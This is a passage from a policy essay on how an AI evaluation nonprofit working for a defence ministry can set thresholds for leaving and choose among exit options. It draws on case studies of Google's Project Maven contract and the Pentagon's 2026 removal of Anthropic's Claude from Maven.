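Tasks can drift from the agreed scope. A ministry that hired a nonprofit to red-team its summarising model might next ask it to check the model's translations, then the model's lists of people named in intercepted messages, and then whether those lists put the right people first. Each request follows naturally from the one before, but the last is close to choosing targets. If staff record their hours against the tasks in the contract, the nonprofit can see what share of its time goes to work outside the contract.

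Late reports are easy to count but hard to interpret, because large institutions miss deadlines for ordinary reasons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon ordered its services to remove Anthropic's products in spring 2026, the Air Force took about a month and a half to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) notes that the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and said nothing about their progress. A ministry that delivers a report six weeks late may be just as slow with its other work. A cut outside the agreed categories is more informative, because someone had to choose to make it.

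A ministry may ignore the findings while advertising the partnership. The nonprofit can't easily judge this by counting repairs, because it may never see them and the ministry is entitled to tolerate a fault. But it can count the ministry's written answers, including "we accept this risk", and compare that total with the number of speeches and press releases that mention the nonprofit.

If the contract requires the ministry to state each year how it has used the work, or allows inspections, the nonprofit can count missing statements and refused visits. Neither proves misuse, but after either one the nonprofit can no longer tell its staff or the public that it knows how the ministry uses the work.

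Departures are harder to interpret, because some people would have left anyway. If an organisation has ten people, each with a 15% chance of leaving in an ordinary year, there is about a 46% chance that at least two will leave that year for reasons unconnected with the contract. The nonprofit should therefore count only people who leave, or opt out of the project, because of the work. Someone other than their manager should ask them why, since few people will admit to a manager that they no longer trust the organisation if they need a reference from that manager.

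The last sign is that the organisation can no longer give up its defence income. The measure, as in the earlier budget example, is how many months the reserve would last if every defence contract ended at once.

### Writing thresholds before signing

Before it signs, the organisation should decide how much of this it will tolerate, while it doesn't yet depend on the money and nobody has spent a year getting to know the officials. Later, the people who know the contract best will often have the most to lose from ending it. If the board has already adopted a threshold, a junior employee can point to a number instead of accusing the director of being too lenient. Thresholds are also fairer to the ministry, which can see in advance what would end the work.

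The figures below are illustrative, for a nonprofit with 20 staff. Nobody has tested them, and another organisation might reasonably choose very different ones.

| Sign | What to count | First warning | Board decides whether to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting tasks | Share of hours spent outside the written scope in a quarter | 10% | 20%, or any work on choosing targets |
| Late reports | Days past the agreed date for clearing a report | 30 | 90 |
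| Cut reports | Cuts outside the agreed categories | 1 | 2 in a year, or 1 that changes a conclusion |
| Ignored findings | Share of serious faults with no written answer after 90 days | 25% | 50%, if the ministry has publicised the partnership |
| Uses that nobody can check | Missing statements of use or refused inspections | 1 | 2 in a row |
| Staff leaving over the work | People who resign or opt out because of it in a year | 1 | 3 |
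| Income it can't give up | Share of income from defence bodies | 15% | 25% |

Suppose the nonprofit has reported 20 serious faults and after 90 days the ministry has answered seven, leaving 65% unanswered. If a minister has also praised the partnership in a speech, the nonprofit has crossed the threshold. The director may still believe the ministry is merely slow and can argue that to the board, but she can't decide alone to wait another year.

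Governments already set limits of this kind for their suppliers. The Senate bill on AI contractors, introduced in October, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate, as Vincent reports. They would also have 72 hours to report security incidents such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities. An evaluator could ask a ministry to meet similar deadlines, such as reporting any forbidden use of the tests within 72 hours.

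A ministry that knows the thresholds could avoid crossing one by answering just over half the findings with a form letter. A rigid rule might also make the nonprofit abandon useful work over a clerical backlog. Crossing a threshold in the last column should therefore oblige the board to meet, perhaps within 14 days, and write down its reasons for staying or going, but should not end the contract automatically. For some events, one occurrence is enough, such as the ministry using the tests on a targeting system after promising not to.

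### Four ways to leave

In a **pause**, the nonprofit stops new testing but keeps the contract and its contacts while the ministry fixes the problem. Analysts who use the model can still rely on the last test, but only until the ministry installs a new version. A pause is easy to reverse, so the nonprofit loses little influence, but the ministry may wait for it to end. The nonprofit can prevent this by announcing that the contract will end after 60 days unless its board votes to resume testing.

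**Letting the contract lapse** means the nonprofit finishes what it promised and declines to renew. The ministry has time to find another tester, and its officials aren't publicly embarrassed, so they may ask the nonprofit for help again. But outsiders aren't told, so they may go on believing that independent experts are checking the model, and the next evaluator may accept the same terms without knowing why the last one left. This option therefore works better when the partnership has become pointless than when it has become dishonest.

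An evaluator can leave and publicly explain why, as Médecins Sans Frontières did in Afghanistan. The explanation warns people who relied on the organisation's name and shows other evaluators what to ask for. Secrecy limits what a departing evaluator can reveal, but it can report results against a threshold without describing any of the faults, as in "13 of our 20 serious findings had no written answer after 90 days". The contract should allow a statement in this form, since officials may object even to the numbers. The ministry will probably be slower to hire the nonprofit again, but everyone else will have a new reason to believe its reports. Public resignations can also influence the partner, as they did when Axon paused its plans for Taser drones.

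The organisation could **leave and campaign** for a new law or for the cancellation of the system. A successful campaign may protect many more people than the organisation's tests could have. But this option gives up the most influence inside the defence body, because officials will see the organisation as an opponent. They may also distrust other safety researchers. Cleared staff can't use secrets in public, so the campaign has to rely largely on evidence that was available without the contract. Campaigning makes most sense when the harm is serious and continuing, and private complaints have failed.

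Leaving and explaining why is probably the best choice for most evaluators that have crossed a threshold. It warns the people who relied on the work, and it doesn't commit a small research group to a political fight it may not have the skills for.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to analyse drone footage. Google was an early partner and supplied open-source software that could help recognise objects in unclassified images, a role it described as modest. When the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later, the company published AI principles that included a pledge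 not to build weapons.

So Google let its Maven contract lapse, by which time its employees had made the reasons public. Palantir, a data analytics company that has long sold to armed forces, took over the work soon afterwards and has been Maven's main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The project grew into a platform on which officers can find a target, compare the aircraft that might strike it and order the attack. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps used the platform with about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team that had more than 2,000.

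Google's departure didn't stop Maven, and it is unclear whether it even delayed it. Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the platform become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget. Google's leaving may have removed some internal opposition, since people who join Palantir usually know that it works for the military. But Google might not have restrained the project by staying, because it was supplying software that anyone could download, including the Pentagon after Google had left.

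Leaving did change Google for a while. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. The protest did not stop the weapons programme, but it may have made other companies more cautious. When the Pentagon pressed AI developers to accept its terms in February 2026, they may still have feared a revolt like Google's, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

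The pledge lasted less than seven years. It had never covered all military work, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a later Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 the company removed the promise about weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued then that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared Google and other firms for its secret and most highly classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The employees' protest that April was far smaller than the one in 2018.

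Google's employees had won a promise that management could withdraw. A nonprofit could make such a promise harder to withdraw, for example by requiring six months' public notice and the consent of an outside panel before it changes its policy on weapons. Google's return also shows that a partner who wants a company's product will work with the company again after it has left. A small evaluator can't count on being taken back, because a ministry can do without it much more easily.

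### Claude in the Iran campaign

Claude reached Maven through a partnership between Anthropic and Palantir that began in November 2024. A person familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main task was to summarise intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

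On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Fortune noted that this was the eve of the war with Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS writes that Maven helped strike more than 1,000. Both accounts are consistent with what CBS News heard, because intelligence summaries help officers draw up target lists, but no published figure shows how many of those targets depended on Claude. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, said humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

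If that is right, this use of Claude did not cross Anthropic's red line on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic did not try to pull Claude out of the war. In early March, while the Pentagon was expelling it as a supplier, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models "at nominal cost and with continuing support from our engineers" for as long as the handover took and the government allowed it.

The deadline moved twice. The first deadline, six months after the initial announcement, was 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. On 2 April Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense. In the new version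 Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, perhaps because a court had blocked one of the government's two designations a week earlier.

Davies could also grant exemptions beyond the deadline. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), a unit seeking one had to show that the work was "mission-critical" and that "no viable alternative exists", and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

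By then most of the bombing was over. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in the 38 days ending in early April. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). So commanders probably had access to Claude for the whole 38 days. At least one service moved sooner. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

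The delay had practical causes. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) and later reporting, Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows built with Claude's coding tool, and Palantir had to find another model and rebuild parts of its software. Each replacement also needed security approval before entering a classified system. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes one expert who said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". A Pentagon technologist said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building things with Claude.

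On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong motive to say this, and he gave no test results. The ban also seems to have had gaps, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos in May, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not yet on public sale.

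### Withdrawing a system and withdrawing advice

A military that relies on a supplier's system may still prefer months of disruption to giving in when the supplier threatens to leave, and the supplier can probably make that threat only once. In February a Pentagon official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), but the Pentagon did not give Anthropic the terms it wanted. Fortune reported that Michael described the moment when he warned Hegseth about depending on one software provider as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". The Pentagon then recruited other suppliers so that it would never depend on one again.

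Carrying out a threat to leave would also be dangerous. If a company cut off a model during a war, officers might have to choose targets with tools they barely knew, and civilians near those targets would bear some of the risk. A responsible supplier therefore has to leave slowly. In Anthropic's case, a slow departure meant the model was probably available until the end of the campaign.

When an evaluator stops advising a ministry, the ministry's analysts can keep using the same model, and the ministry keeps every report. The evaluator can withdraw only its name and future testing. It therefore can't threaten disruption to get better terms, but it can leave in the middle of a crisis without endangering anyone who depends on a working system.

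The next test may matter a lot, because military AI now changes quickly. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. If four suppliers each release a new model every three months (an invented figure), two or three new models will arrive during a 60-day notice period. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon went from one supplier to eight on its most sensitive networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. An evaluator's findings about an earlier model may soon be of little use in judging the one in use.

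The worst time to leave is while the ministry is replacing a model, because the old results no longer apply and officers have not yet learned how the new model fails. An evaluator that has to leave then could first finish testing the new model, if it does not object to that work, or tell the official responsible for accidents, in writing, that nobody has tested the model.

An evaluator can prepare for leaving from the start by putting an expiry date on every report. Each report would name the model version tested and state that the findings lapse after a year or when the ministry replaces that version, whichever comes first. The contract would forbid the ministry from citing a lapsed report in public. After the evaluator leaves, the ministry could still learn from the old reports, but it could not present them as evidence about a model the evaluator had never tested.
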